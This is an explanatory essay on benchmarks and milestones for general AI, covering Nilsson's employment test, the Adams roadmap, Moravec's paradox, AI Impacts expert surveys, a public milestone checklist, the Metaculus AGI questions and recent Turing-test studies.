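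Nilsson also proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample of jobs he showed in his lectures begins with meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner and receptionist. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his proposal, reproduces a list of 22 jobs, and notes that a cleaner's job already includes everything in the coffee test.

At least nine of the 22 jobs require a body, among them roofer's helper, dishwasher and small engine repairer. A program without a robot could therefore do at most 13 of them, or 59 percent. That is still "most" of the jobs, so read literally, the roadmap could be completed by a program that can't do physical tasks such as making coffee. Nilsson wanted a general system that people could teach to do any job, but a separate machine for each job would raise the fraction just as much as one machine that had learned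 them all.

### Fourteen areas of competence

Adams and colleagues list 14 areas of human competence that a full set of tasks for any scenario should cover: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (physical skill), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modeling oneself and others, building and creating, and handling quantities. The list is meant to keep a scenario from testing only what is convenient.

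One of their sample tasks, from the virtual preschool, tests whether a system can track what someone else believes. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The correct answer is the red box, although the ball is no longer there.

Another task, from the robot preschool, tests whether a robot can sense the position of its own body. A teacher bends the robot into a pose, and the robot has to stand up straight and then return to the pose. A psychologist could learn something about a child from this task, but much less about a machine, because a robot with sensors in its joints can record the angles and replay them. Factories have long programmed industrial robots this way.

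The group foresaw a related weakness. Someone could pass a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each one and adding a simple selector. The group calls this a "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that selects one of several pieces of code. Agent57's 57 separately trained Atari players would be a collection of this kind. Adams and colleagues do not rule out that human intelligence works this way, but they don't want to encourage the approach. They propose including many tasks that require learning, so that even the separate programs would have to learn a good deal. They also prefer broad families of tasks, set in any preschool or any textbook instead of one that the developers know in advance.

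They refused to put the 14 areas in order. Researchers who worked on deep learning or on robots that develop like infants usually wanted to begin with perception and movement, while those who worked with formal logic wanted to begin with language and inference. Any official order would have favored one group's approach. The same concern made them wary of turning the roadmap into a competition, because its organizers would have to decide which tasks came first or counted most.

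They also didn't offer an exact score. If a system did well on tasks from 25 percent of the areas, in several scenarios, they thought its creators could reasonably claim interesting progress toward AGI. At 50 percent the progress would be very substantial, and at 90 percent the creators could say they were almost there. These judgments have to be rough, because a system with no physical skill could still do well in 13 of the 14 areas, or 93 percent, and so count as "almost there."

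### Exams before coffee

On the map, a machine that developed like a child would learn to handle objects long before it sat exams. Real systems did well on exams first. In a 2017 pilot study, the OECD asked experts how well AI could answer the literacy questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, and they judged it ahead of most adults. In 2023 OpenAI reported actual exam results for its language model GPT-4. It scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, ahead of about 93 percent of test takers. It scored only 2 out of 5 on each of two advanced high school English exams, which include essays on how an author achieves an effect, a task close to the critical reading in the roadmap. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best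 high school students, reaching the gold medal standard.

Robots were only beginning to make coffee by 2025. Electronics360's *AI robot tackles coffee-making while also tackling real-world challenges* (2025) reports that a team at Edinburgh University presented a robot in March 2025 that makes coffee and adapts to obstacles. Later that year, Sunday Robotics showed its wheeled robot Memo preparing an espresso. Jacobs, in *The age of household robots might finally be here*, describes how Memo filled the filter with ground coffee, pressed the coffee down with controlled force, locked the filter into the machine and brought the finished cup to its recipient. These are the delicate parts of the Wozniak test. The rest, from the stranger's front door to the search for the coffee, requires the robot to cope with a home it has never seen. WFTV, a Florida television station, reports that this remains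 the harder challenge for home robots.

Demonstrations can also mislead. In TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons*, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says that most of the humanoid robots people see are either remotely controlled or limited to set paths and chores. The article also reports that a person off to the side was steering Neo, a home robot that 1X launched in October 2025 as ready for consumers.

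But robots have been improving fast. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of everyday challenges for humanoid robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He believed home robots were 15 years away, yet robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The significance of such successes is harder to judge. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still counts folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks for robots, one they are only now learning to do.

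Forecasts of when a robot will pass the coffee test depend partly on how strict the test is. An undated copy of a question on the prediction site Manifold shows a 56 percent chance that a robot will pass in one unfamiliar house before 2029. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2034 for a stricter version, with three unfamiliar homes and no mistakes allowed. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the market is small and uses play money, and Gunz, who writes for an investment firm, doesn't identify the experts.

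### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, seems paradoxical because people judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes them. They expect calculus, which takes years of study, to be harder for a computer than picking up a cup, which they do without thinking.

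Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and humans inherited the resulting abilities, which we use without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we're not especially good at it. On this account, a task feels easy when evolution has already given us most of the ability it requires, but engineers have to build that ability into a machine from scratch.

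For language models, the available training data also offers a simpler explanation. People have written an enormous amount about history, law and mathematics that a model can train on, but there is no comparable record of how hard to grip a glass. Tony Zhao, one of the engineers behind Memo, told Jacobs that the lack of a "robotics internet" is a major obstacle. His company tries to make up for it by having people do real chores in $400 gloves full of sensors, so that the robot can learn from their grip and finger movements.

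If robots lag only because data is missing, they could catch up quickly once companies have collected enough of it, but if evolution has built in something that data can't easily replace, progress should stay slow. Robots beat Holson's challenges quickly, which fits the first explanation better, but performing a set of household skills is still much easier than working in an unfamiliar house.

### Does this refute the roadmap?

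It would refute a roadmap that required machines to master the skills of infancy before those of high school, but Adams and colleagues had already rejected that reading of their roadmap. They left the competencies unordered because some researchers would start with language. Their school scenario also lets hidden staff do the system's seeing and hearing, which makes sense only if a machine might be ready for school before it can see or hear well.

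The research institute MIRI did rank some of the same tests. From least to most demanding, it listed the coffee test, a "robot college student test" from Ben Goertzel, one of the roadmap's co-authors, and Nilsson's employment test. In Goertzel's test, a robot enrolls at a university, attends classes like anyone else and gets a degree. Exam results are only partial evidence against this ranking. They show that AI can do the academic part of the college test before it can do the physical part of the coffee test, but a robot that attends classes also has to find the room and open the door.

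Good exam results do not show that language models have passed the roadmap's school scenario either. In that scenario, the system starts from a few basic concepts, such as number and variable, and works through a textbook using the methods the book teaches. A model trained on a large share of the world's textbooks can answer the final questions without showing that it could learn this way. It also hasn't had to get along with a class. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that tests designed for people rely on the assumption that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A teenager who passes a reading exam can almost certainly make coffee too, so examiners don't check, but the same result is not evidence that a machine can.

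The roadmap is still useful as a list of things to test, but its map is much less useful than it was. A milestone's distance from the newborn's corner shows roughly how old a person would be on reaching it. This distance was never meant to forecast when machines would reach the milestone, and it has turned out to be a poor guide to what is difficult for them. Milestone lists with dates make firmer predictions about order, which researchers can check.

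### A decathlon instead of a map

One way to avoid the problem of order is to test each ability in its own event and add up the results. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) proposed this in *I-athlon*, modelled on the Olympic decathlon, which an athlete can win without coming first in any event. (Sam Adams also worked on the roadmap, and Murray Campbell helped build Deep Blue.) They describe 21 candidate events, including planning, translation, common-sense physics and the control of a body. Software would generate and score the tests, so that developers couldn't prepare for particular questions. Each event would have five levels, four based on the results of human volunteers and a fifth for superhuman performance. Most events would combine a few abilities, because a set of narrow programs, with a switch to choose between them, could again do well on tests of one ability at a time. The total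 would matter more than any single result, and its formula would have to give more weight to events that reveal more about intelligence. The three expected agreement on this to be hard. Such a total can also hide a complete failure in one event, such as controlling a body.

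## Dated milestone lists: expert surveys and a public checklist

The 2009 roadmap ordered milestones by the age at which people reach them. Another way to order milestones is to ask AI researchers when they expect machines to reach each one. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, began doing this with several colleagues in 2016 and has repeated the survey three times. The predicted dates imply an order, and enough years have passed to check part of it.

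### How the surveys turn opinions into dates

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The questionnaire covered 32 tasks, from the video game Angry Birds to original mathematics. Each respondent saw only a few tasks, and some tasks received as few as 24 answers.

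Some respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. They report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

The year when respondents' average probability reaches 50 percent isn't always a date the typical respondent would accept. Suppose three people put the chance that a task will be feasible by 2040 at 90, 40 and 20 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the reported date is 2040, although two of the three think the task probably won't be feasible by then.

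In 2016, survey respondents expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone reached, in three years. They expected machines to transcribe accented speech in a noisy room in 7.8 years, translate as well as an untrained bilingual person in 8, and handle telephone banking in 8.2. They expected a robot that could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometers of city streets in 11.8 years. The last milestone they expected was a machine that routinely proves theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, in 43.4 years, or about 2059.

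For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 replies (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They raised the number of tasks to 39 and collected about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any chose to.

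Respondents expected AI to do most of the tasks within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years) and the publishable theorems, now expected in 2045 (22 years).

The team had also asked about 32 of these tasks in 2022. In the year between the surveys, 21 of the dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Over the same period, the date for machines that can do everything moved 13 years earlier. Dates for tasks that people already expect soon can't move much earlier, but the contrast still suggests that respondents didn't base their general forecast on their forecasts for particular tasks.

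### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

Grace and her colleagues asked about full human-level ability in two ways. One group of respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation.

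| Survey | Respondents | 50 percent chance: all tasks | 50 percent chance: all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The most recent figures come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10 percent of the people invited replied, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to choose whom to invite. The answers predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

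The gap between the two dates is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet in every survey it is more than fifty years later. The 2016 answers about AI research have the same problem. Respondents expected machines to take over the job of AI researcher in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, while the forecast for every task, which presumably includes AI research, was 45 years.

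Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. This difference seems too small to explain the gap, unless many respondents expected a disruption lasting decades. The order of the questions is a more likely cause. The question about all occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

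Respondents may also have answered a different question, about when employers will replace people, even though the instructions read "Think feasibility, not adoption." The mistake is easy to make. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review the survey in their RAND study, describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Forecast dates can change a lot depending on how the question is asked, even when the difference shouldn't affect the answer. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put them 34 years away. The published date averages the two. A single date from these surveys is therefore weak evidence of when something will happen. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed nearly the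 same. Both general forecasts have moved earlier in each survey since 2022.

### Ten forecasts from 2016 and what happened

The order of the tasks may be more reliable than the dates, since a respondent whose dates are all too late can still rank the tasks correctly. The table compares the 2016 forecasts for ten of the 32 tasks with the best evidence of success. The ten were chosen to cover games, writing, mathematics, music and physical work.

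| Task | Forecast | Best evidence | Achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | No widely recognized win | Unclear |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | Probably |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Robots can fold some items, but still find it hard | Not shown |
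| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players in 2019 | Nearly |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote such code in 2021 | Yes, with a reservation |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline on the usual 57 games in 2020 | Yes, for those games |
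| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an advanced US history exam in 2023 | Yes |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | An AI-generated band passed a million monthly Spotify listeners in 2025 | Not shown |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No known case | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 out of 120 points on a past Putnam paper in 2025 | Very probably |

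Most of these verdicts can be disputed. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, but the task requires only play good enough to win, and a single tournament depends so much on luck that a victory would prove little. AlphaStar beat strong professionals, but DeepMind did not show that it could beat the very best half the time. The Python task assumes that the system has only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex produced the right output but did not meet that condition, because it had trained on a vast amount of public code that must have included many sorting programs. DeepSeek's result came from an old contest, and its own experts graded the answers, but the result agrees with the gold-medal scores that other companies' models earned at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

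A forecast that a task will be "feasible" is hard to prove wrong if nobody tries the task. The large laboratories, for example, have put far less work into Angry Birds than into Go or StarCraft. One of them might have built a champion within a year if it had tried, in which case the task was feasible even though nobody did it.

One way to score the order is to count the first six tasks for which the table has some form of yes (including "nearly" and "probably") as achieved, and treat the other four as coming later. The researchers then had 24 of the 38 pairs of tasks with a known order right, or 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without Angry Birds, whose status is unclear, they had 24 of 32 right, or 75 percent. These percentages are rough because there are only ten tasks and several verdicts are debatable.

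Of the 14 pairs that the researchers put in the wrong order, 11 involve Angry Birds or laundry, which they expected early, and two more involve the Putnam contest, which they expected last. They ordered the six achieved tasks almost exactly right, and their only clear error was to put Python slightly ahead of Atari.

All six also came earlier than forecast, by about a year for poker and 25 years for the Putnam, while laundry is at least four years late. The researchers were too pessimistic about games, code and mathematics and too optimistic about a household chore. Moravec had described this difference between abstract and physical skills almost thirty years earlier, yet the researchers still expected a robot to fold shirts before a program could write a school essay.

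Ten tasks are too few to establish how well AI researchers forecast. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Loosely worded milestones make the shortage worse, because people can't judge whether a forecast was right if they disagree about whether the task has been achieved.

### A public checklist from toys to "meta-intelligence"

Some milestone lists date a milestone only after an AI has reached it. Since 2022, one AI enthusiast has kept a public checklist that starts with tic-tac-toe and ends with an AI that can coordinate huge numbers of people, perhaps everyone. He sorts the milestones into groups that he describes as progressively more complex, and tries to list the items in each group from easiest to hardest. When he judges that an AI has reached a milestone, he ticks it and adds a year and a credit. In version 0.4, from 2026,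 he had ticked 28 of the 82 items.

| Group, in the author's order | Ticked | Example of a ticked item | Example of an open item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy-level | 9 of 10 | Beat humans at Diplomacy | Win a real car race |
| Digital | 4 of 9 | Pass a bar exam | Train an adult to do a task |
| Physical | 2 of 10 | Cut a person's hair | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home |
| Athlete-level | 0 of 6 | None | Beat humans at tennis |
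| Storytelling | 0 of 6 | None | Publish a story in a major magazine |
| Artistic | 4 of 7 | Win an art competition | Play live jazz with a group |
| Social | 6 of 8 | Respond to emotions with empathy | Know when to ask for help |
| Economic | 0 of 9 | None | Run a profitable service alone for a year |
| Intimate | 2 of 9 | Befriend someone for two years | Put a child to sleep |
| Meta-intelligence | 1 of 8 | Create new explanations of the world | Get bored and look for new challenges |

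Only 15 of the 28 ticks are on the first 28 items, where all of them would be if AI had advanced through the list in order. The other 13 are scattered over the remaining 54 items. Earlier items are still more likely to have a tick (54 percent against 24 percent), so the order has some value, but it is far from cumulative. The social group comes seventh and is three-quarters complete, while the athletic and storytelling groups before it have no ticks.

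The order holds up better within groups. In the intimate group, for example, the two ticked items are the first two. But the author moved some items in 2026 so that difficulty would rise within each group, and by then he could see which ones AI had reached, so the current order can't be used to test whether he predicted the sequence.

The ticks also belong to different systems. Deep Blue earned the tick for chess, a robot musician called Shimon earned the one for playing live with a human, and the companion chatbot Replika earned the one for friendship. Even a complete set of ticks could come from 82 separate machines, which is similar to the concern the 2009 roadmap raises about a "big switch statement".

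The total also overstates recent progress, since 14 of the 28 achievements date from before 2022, when the author first posted the list. These include a robot seal from 2004 that people find endearing and a robot that copied scenes with a paintbrush in 2013. He added the digital group only in 2026, three years after GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which is now the group's first item.

He awards every tick himself, and a stricter judge could reasonably remove half a dozen. He counts an artwork that sold for more than $100,000 as AI-generated, but it came from a fixed procedure that an artist programmed, which most people wouldn't call AI. The tick for empathy rests on a study of chatbots' written replies to patients' questions, which is evidence that a model can write a kind answer but not that it can recognize grief in someone's face or voice. The ticks for discussing philosophy "meaningfully"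 and for adding value to a discussion of strategy have no stated test.

The total also depends on how finely the author divides a skill. Four items concern a cryptocurrency created by an AI and differ only in its market value, five concern a robot nanny for different ages or numbers of children, and car racing appears twice. Merging each of these sets into one item would leave 74 milestones and raise the completed share from 34 to 38 percent without any change in what machines can do.

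The author wanted milestones that would motivate young researchers, and says this mattered more to him than exact definitions. The list may well motivate them, but it can't be used to measure how far AI has come.

### What makes a milestone worth forecasting

A forecasting milestone needs a clear test of success, set in advance. It should also be important, either because it requires an ability that AI systems lack or because reaching it would change the economy or society. "Beat the best players at Angry Birds" has a reasonably clear test but isn't important in either way, while "Discuss philosophy meaningfully" may be important but lacks a clear test.

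A milestone should also test the ability people care about, rather than a substitute that predicts that ability only in humans. The bar exam, for example, is a substitute for practicing law. It supplies all the facts of a case in a booklet, while a lawyer has to find them, remember them for months and notice which ones are missing. Such tests are attractive because they are easy to score, but a closed setting with clear answers also tends to suit machines. This may partly explain why forecasters have been too pessimistic about games and exams but too optimistic about self-driving cars, which have to cope with real streets.

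Finally, a milestone should be hard to pass without the ability it is meant to test. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of prose and poetry by a computer program called Racter, came out in 1984. It would have met the milestone "an AI publishes a book", although it attracted attention mainly because a computer had written it. The bestseller task in Grace's surveys has the same weakness, since curiosity alone could sell enough copies. In a better test, critics would judge a novel on its merits, and no human would have supplied the plot or edited the text.

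A milestone worded as "the first time an AI does X" is especially easy to meet by luck or with a stunt. A success rate on a random sample is more robust. For example, an AI could attempt every request in a random sample of open requests for fixes from many public software projects, and the score would be the number of its solutions that the maintainers accept. The threshold could start at 10 percent and rise later, so the same test would serve for years and show gradual progress instead of a single pass. Grading tasks by how long they take a skilled person has a similar advantage. An equivalent test for robots would be to do the laundry, clean up and cook a meal in several randomly chosen homes, with no more help than a house guest would need.

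Such tests have their own problem, because AI changes the work they sample. Once AI can handle the easy software requests, people will use it to clear them, leaving the hard ones open. The success rate could then fall while the systems improve. Freezing the sample would keep the difficulty constant, but the solutions would eventually appear online and enter training data. The maintainers who judged the original solutions would also have moved on, so the tester would need another way to grade new ones.

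## Metaculus's two questions on general AI: from a video game to a two-hour conversation

Metaculus is a website where the public forecasts future events, and each question specifies in advance what will count as a yes. Two of these questions are widely quoted as forecasts of AGI. The user Anthony posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

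| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test the meaning of pronouns | 90 percent on average, and at least 75 percent in every subject, on a 57-subject test called MMLU |
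| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section | 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a coding test called APPS, on the first try |
| Game or robot | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The easier question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. An early copy of that Metaculus page sets the same four tests but calls a system that passes them AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) still described it as a question about the "first AGI", so anyone quoting an old forecast needs to check which set of tests it refers to.

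The early copy describes the four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. This understates the difficulty of the SAT test, which requires a 75th-percentile score that three quarters of the students who take the exam don't reach.

### What "unified" rules out

Both questions require a "single unified software system". According to the early copy, such a system could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or name the objects on the screen and report its progress while playing the game. This rule excludes a bundle of specialized programs, which the 2009 roadmap called a "big switch statement".

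The rule matters for claims that the easier question is nearly settled. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argued that AI had met every criterion but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. But these are three models from a five-year period, and the question requires one. A single recent model could very probably pass both written tests, so the objection matters little for those. It matters more for the game, because the agents that have done best at Montezuma's Revenge can't hold a conversation.

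### The two written tests

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

GPT-3 fell short of 90 percent, with best scores of 89.7 percent on the original set of schemas and 77.7 percent on WinoGrande, the larger and harder set cited as an example in the question. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande. Google reported 90.9 percent for PaLM 2 in 2023, so a general language model has met this criterion, though three years later than Mollick's account implies.

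OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile. This is well above the 75th percentile that the question requires. Blockchain.News gives the threshold as 75 percent, which is a different standard.

However, the question also requires the system to work from images of the exam pages alone, and allows fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. Training data drawn from much of the public internet probably includes far more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't inspect it to check. Models have since earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, so the ability is no longer in doubt, but it may never be possible to prove that a commercial model met the limit on training data.

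### Montezuma's Revenge in frames

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze of 24 rooms full of keys, doors and traps. The player earns no points until reaching the first key, which requires climbing down ladders, jumping to a rope and avoiding a rolling skull. One mistake can end the attempt. A system that learns from points, as DQN did, therefore has almost nothing to learn from.

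An Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so the limit of 100 hours comes to

$$100 \times 3{,}600 \times 60 = 21.6 \text{ million frames.}$$

Game-playing agents usually choose an action once every four frames, which leaves 5.4 million decisions. Earlier agents needed far more.

| Agent | Frames of play | Multiple of the limit | Result at Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 9 | No points |
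| Random Network Distillation (2018) | 1.97 billion | 91 | Found all 24 rooms in its best runs |
| MEME (2022) | 390 million | 18 | Beat the human baseline score |

OpenAI's Random Network Distillation rewarded its agent for reaching unfamiliar screens, which encouraged exploration before the agent had earned any points. Its 1.97 billion frames amount to more than a year of continuous play. DeepMind's MEME was about five times faster, but an agent can beat the human score without visiting every room.

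The 100-hour limit was a sensible obstacle for agents that learn from scratch by trial and error, but it may be a much smaller one for a language model already trained on text about what keys and ladders are for. In September 2026 an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the puzzle game Portal from start to finish. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains that the game stayed paused while the model computed its moves, and that only about two of the 24 hours were actual play. The Metaculus rule counts hours of play, so a model playing Montezuma's Revenge with the same pauses would probably finish well within the limit. But the software also gave Astra its character's position, while the Metaculus rule allows only the picture and the standard controls. Portal is also a famous game with many published walkthroughs, so finishing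 it is weak evidence that a model can learn a game.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's test of an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, regards the easier question as already resolved "in spirit". It says that only the rule about a unified system and the Atari game keep the question open. That reading leaves out a lot, because the game is the only one of the four tests in which a system has to learn something during the test rather than rely on what it already knows.

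### Turing's game and Loebner's prize

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a parlor game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, and an interrogator tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

Turing expected the machine to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. In his sample dialogue, it takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and its answer is off by 100. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People have often treated this figure as the pass mark, but he offered it only as a forecast.

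The American businessman Hugh Loebner turned the idea into a contest. He announced a prize in 1990 and the first contest took place the following year. The most humanlike program each year won a bronze medal. The silver prize, worth $25,000, was for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a typed conversation, and the gold prize, worth $100,000, was for one that could also handle sound and images. Nobody ever won silver or gold. Loebner died in 2016, and the last contest took place in 2019, a few months before Anthony's question opened, so the question's first criterion depended on a prize that was no longer being contested.

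This leaves open what a test "of the type" would be. Loebner's conversations lasted five minutes in some years and about 25 in others. The choice of judges matters too. In a 2014 contest, a program posing as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of its judges that it was human, and the organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Critics objected, as Port recalls in *Tehisaru tajub kaasroboti inimlikkust päris inimesest ehedamana*, that judges forgive clumsy answers from a child with limited English.

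### Five minutes with a stranger

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much more careful test in 2025. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were students and paid online volunteers, who took turns as judges and as the humans being judged. Some models received a "persona" prompt to act like a young, rather introverted person who knows internet slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

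| System | Judges chose it as the human | Judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if judges did no better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Only GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 passed, and only with a persona. Turing allowed judges to be right up to 70 percent of the time, and both models meet that standard even without a persona, about 25 years later than he predicted.

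The study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026. Rao (2026) reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two models had passed, and Popular AI (2026) reported in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without adding new knowledge or reasoning ability. Much of what a five-minute test measures must therefore be style. Most judges made small talk and asked about the other person's day, and the typical game had only about eight messages. The judges who did best said something bizarre or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, but few did either.

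A reversed Turing test shows how much the result depends on the judge. Researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven language models question a hidden partner, either one of 20 volunteers or another model. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that the judges correctly recognized people in 123 of 140 tests, but also took the AI for a person in 95 of the other 98. They answered "human" nearly every time and were right in only 53 percent of the 238 tests. In Jones and Bergen's version, a judge has to choose between two partners, so a habit of calling everyone human can't affect the result.

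Mollick thinks GPT-4.5's result meets the Loebner criterion, and it probably does under the loosest reading, with five minutes and ordinary judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes this criterion as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can adapt to the system's weaknesses in a way a fixed exam can't. On that reading, which seems closer to the word "reliably" in the question, a pass would require judges who know how language models fail and try to expose them.

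### Two hours with an opponent

The harder question removes much of this ambiguity. Its judges have two hours, are told to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants, and can send pictures and recordings.

The length of the conversation alone makes a large difference. Suppose that each question and answer has a 2 percent chance of giving the machine away. In a five-minute conversation with four exchanges, the machine would go undetected 92 percent of the time ($0.98^4$). At the same pace, a two-hour conversation would have 96 exchanges, and the machine would go undetected only about 14 percent of the time ($0.98^{96}$).

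A long conversation can also test learning and consistency. The judge can teach an invented card game in the first ten minutes and ask to play it an hour later, or return to an early answer and ask for an explanation that fits everything said since. Turing imagined a similar test, in which an examiner asks a poet why "a spring day" wouldn't do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. A persona can supply slang, but the model has to invent a life story and remember it to keep its answers consistent.

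A judge can expose a machine in ways that have little to do with its intelligence. The judge could ask for something that the model's developer forbids, such as an insult or instructions for a crime, and treat a stiff refusal as proof. A public chatbot could fail this way even if it could otherwise imitate a person perfectly. A company could train a model without those limits for the test, but it has good reasons not to.

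A later Metaculus question about long Turing tests is stricter about who takes part. All the judges, and all the humans they compare with the machine, must be experts on how current AI systems fail. But the threshold is low. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 percent of the human participants. With five humans and one machine, the machine would pass if half the judges mistook a human for it. A judge guessing at random would make that mistake five times out of six, so the test is only meaningful if the judges are good at identifying the machine.

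No AI is known to have passed a two-hour test under either set of rules. We can't tell from Jones and Bergen's result how close current models are to passing, because the conversations were less than a twentieth as long and the judges had no special training.

### The knowledge test, the code and the car

The harder question's other requirements include tests that models can already largely pass and one that robots have barely begun to attempt. OpenAI's o1 model averaged about 92 percent on MMLU in 2024, which meets the required average of 90 percent. The requirement of 75 percent in every subject is less reliable because some of the test's answers are wrong. Researchers who rechecked part of MMLU in 2024 found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. A model that knows virology well can therefore fail the whole requirement by scoring below 75 percent in that one subject,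 and a model that reaches 75 percent may have learned the mistakes.

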